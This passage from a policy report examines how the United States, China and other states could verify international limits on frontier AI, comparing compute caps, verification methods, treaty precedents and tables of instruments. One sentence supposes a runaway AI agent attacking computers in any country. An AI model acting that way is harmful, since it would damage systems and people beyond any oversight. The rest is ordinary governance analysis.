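$$1.1 \times 10^6 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

in 90 days. That is nearly seven times the compute behind Grok 4, before counting what Huawei will make next year. A complete embargo would therefore leave China able to train frontier models with chips that report to no one, and export controls so far have slowed its developers by months, not years.

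The other gap is chips inside the United States. American law could cover them, but if the United States acted alone, it would take on a burden its main rival doesn't share.

This coalition is perhaps more useful as a bargaining tool. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal to pace AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The claim about what China will accept seems right, but the threat is riskier because China can retaliate and has little reason to trust that the pressure would end once it agreed.

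### The United States and China together

The United States and China have authority over nearly all the frontier developers and most of the chips. If they agreed, every instrument would be possible in principle, including inspections, repeated training runs and trusted clusters. They could also bind most other countries, since almost anyone who wants a large cluster has to buy from American or Chinese suppliers. The MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) starts from such a coalition for this reason.

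The choice of what to limit matters a great deal because the United States and China start from unequal positions. If they capped any single training run at $10^{27}$ FLOP, both could reach the cap, since a 90-day run of that size takes about 320,000 chips of H100 speed, less than a third of what China has. This would let China catch up, which Beijing would like but Washington might not. Capping the number of chips at present levels would instead freeze China at its current 5% share. A limit per run seems more plausible, though the United States would still have far more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

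The most relevant work on how the two could check each other is Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Its 12 authors are American, Chinese and European, and they published it on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. They start by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "Keep AI under human control", for example, is not checkable, whereas "evaluators tested this model before release" is. They then discuss three complementary ways to verify such claims:

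- **Oversight-based** verification presumably relies on people and institutions, such as auditors who examine a developer's records.
- **Proof-based** verification would supply technical evidence for a claim, for instance by matching fingerprints of a model's weights.
- **Infrastructure-based** verification would monitor the chips and data centers.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the United States and China could do verification research that both trust, since a device designed only by American engineers will not reassure China. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing, and talks with authorities and industry. The paper is a research agenda more than a draft agreement, but it shows that experts from both countries can at least describe the problem in the same terms.

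IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the official dialogue prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for the risks of rapid growth in capabilities. The two governments could begin with the measures that reveal least: tests of open-weight models, contact points, and declarations of the largest training runs. Each could also make later inspections easier by building its AI data centers away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. This costs little if done before construction starts but is very expensive afterwards.

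Few actors would escape the agreement, but those that did would be hard to reach. It would not recall open weights already in circulation or find a group running them on one server. Both governments might also exempt their armed forces and intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover how each government would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Other countries would have reason to resent limits they had no part in setting. GCSP notes that India and many poorer countries care mainly about who gets access to frontier models and on what terms.

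### Nearly all states

Near-universal membership best suits instruments that depend on broad participation and require members to disclose little. A runaway agent can attack computers in any country, so every country needs a contact point for incidents. A common definition of a serious incident, a ban on using AI to build biological weapons, and legal protection for people who report violations to an international body also become more useful with each country that joins.

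The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates. The treaty has 187 signatories, but it can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China have signed without ratifying. The network has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests, but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly let the incident system and the technical secretariat start work before the binding parts take effect, and they should not let any one state's delay block the whole agreement.

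Taiwan poses an unusual problem for a UN treaty because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but isn't a UN member. The IAEA has faced the same difficulty since 1971, and it still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States. A similar arrangement might work for chip factories if China tolerated it.

In practice, some countries escape even a universal agreement. The strongest can veto action against themselves, and some weak ones lack the staff to inspect a data center. Countries can also join late. China and France, both nuclear powers, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. The treaty was useful in the meantime, but a delay that long may be too long for AI.

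### What is verifiable today and after five years of work

In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
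| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing is politically limited because the giver has to tolerate the risk of misuse. Pooling gets the best rating because members of a joint project can normally see what happens to their contributions. Weapons get the worst rating because they move around and armed forces don't want rivals to know how the weapons behave.

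Most proposals for monitoring frontier AI belong in the fifth row, where the answer changes from no to yes. That change depends on the hardware that states choose. Harack and colleagues think that focused work could produce separate verification devices, such as monitors for network equipment, in as little as several months. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread and might need help from both Nvidia and Huawei. This favors starting with devices outside the chip and using the confidential computing that chips already have.

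The five years start when governments make a serious effort, which would take more than a few pilots on server racks. The ratings also mostly cover technical feasibility, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal and commercial obstacles, or concerns about sovereignty, may stop an agreement before the technology does. Still, waiting for perfect tools would be a mistake because, as Scher and Thiergart argue, several incomplete mechanisms can together form an effective system, and strong verification could itself make governments more willing to negotiate.

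### The instruments compared

Intrusiveness means how much a developer or state would have to reveal or permit. The intrusiveness ratings are rough judgments, and readiness is as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Readiness | Parties needed | Intrusiveness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of models and training runs | In force in the EU; partial rules in California and China | One large market to start; the US and China for full coverage | Low | Internal models; outdated thresholds |
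| Reports of serious incidents | In force in the EU and California | Developers' home governments, with contact points everywhere | Low | No duty to warn other states |
| Outside testing | In use, mostly voluntary | A developer that consents or a government that can compel it | Medium; high with access to weights | A pass is weak evidence of safety |
| Checks of inference | Working software; pilot in preparation | Provider and verifier | Medium | No tests on frontier models |
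| Repeating training segments | Small experiments | Both rivals, with a trusted cluster | High | Forged records; reinforcement learning |
| Compute accounting with sensors and taps | Single-chip tests and simulations | Data-center owner and verifier | Medium | Errors large enough to hide a training run |
| Location checks on chips | In use on more than 100,000 chips | Chip supplier and owner | Low | Don't show what a chip is doing |
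| Signed records and licenses in chips | Designs and partial prototypes | American and Chinese chip designers | Medium for records; high for licenses | Distrust of a rival's chips; older chips |
| Chip registry | Feasible with existing sales records | Five chip-supplying governments, plus China for its own chips | Low to medium | Smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Satellite searches | In use | None besides the verifier | Low | Sites below about 10 MW; concealment |
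| Searches of electricity records | Tested on sample data | Host state and its utilities | Medium | Falsified records; power from off the grid |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Proposed in the US, never finalized | Governments of the main cloud providers | Medium | Front companies; uncooperative providers |
| On-site inspections | Methods ready; no agreement | Host state | High | Little evidence of past software use |
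| Whistleblower protection | Partial laws in the EU and California | Each employer's government | Low | Projects run by the state itself |
| Fines and market restrictions | In force in the EU; no fines yet | One large market | Low | Developers that don't sell there |
| Denial of chips | In use, but not to enforce an AI agreement | The US and its chip-making allies | High | Retaliation; China's own production |
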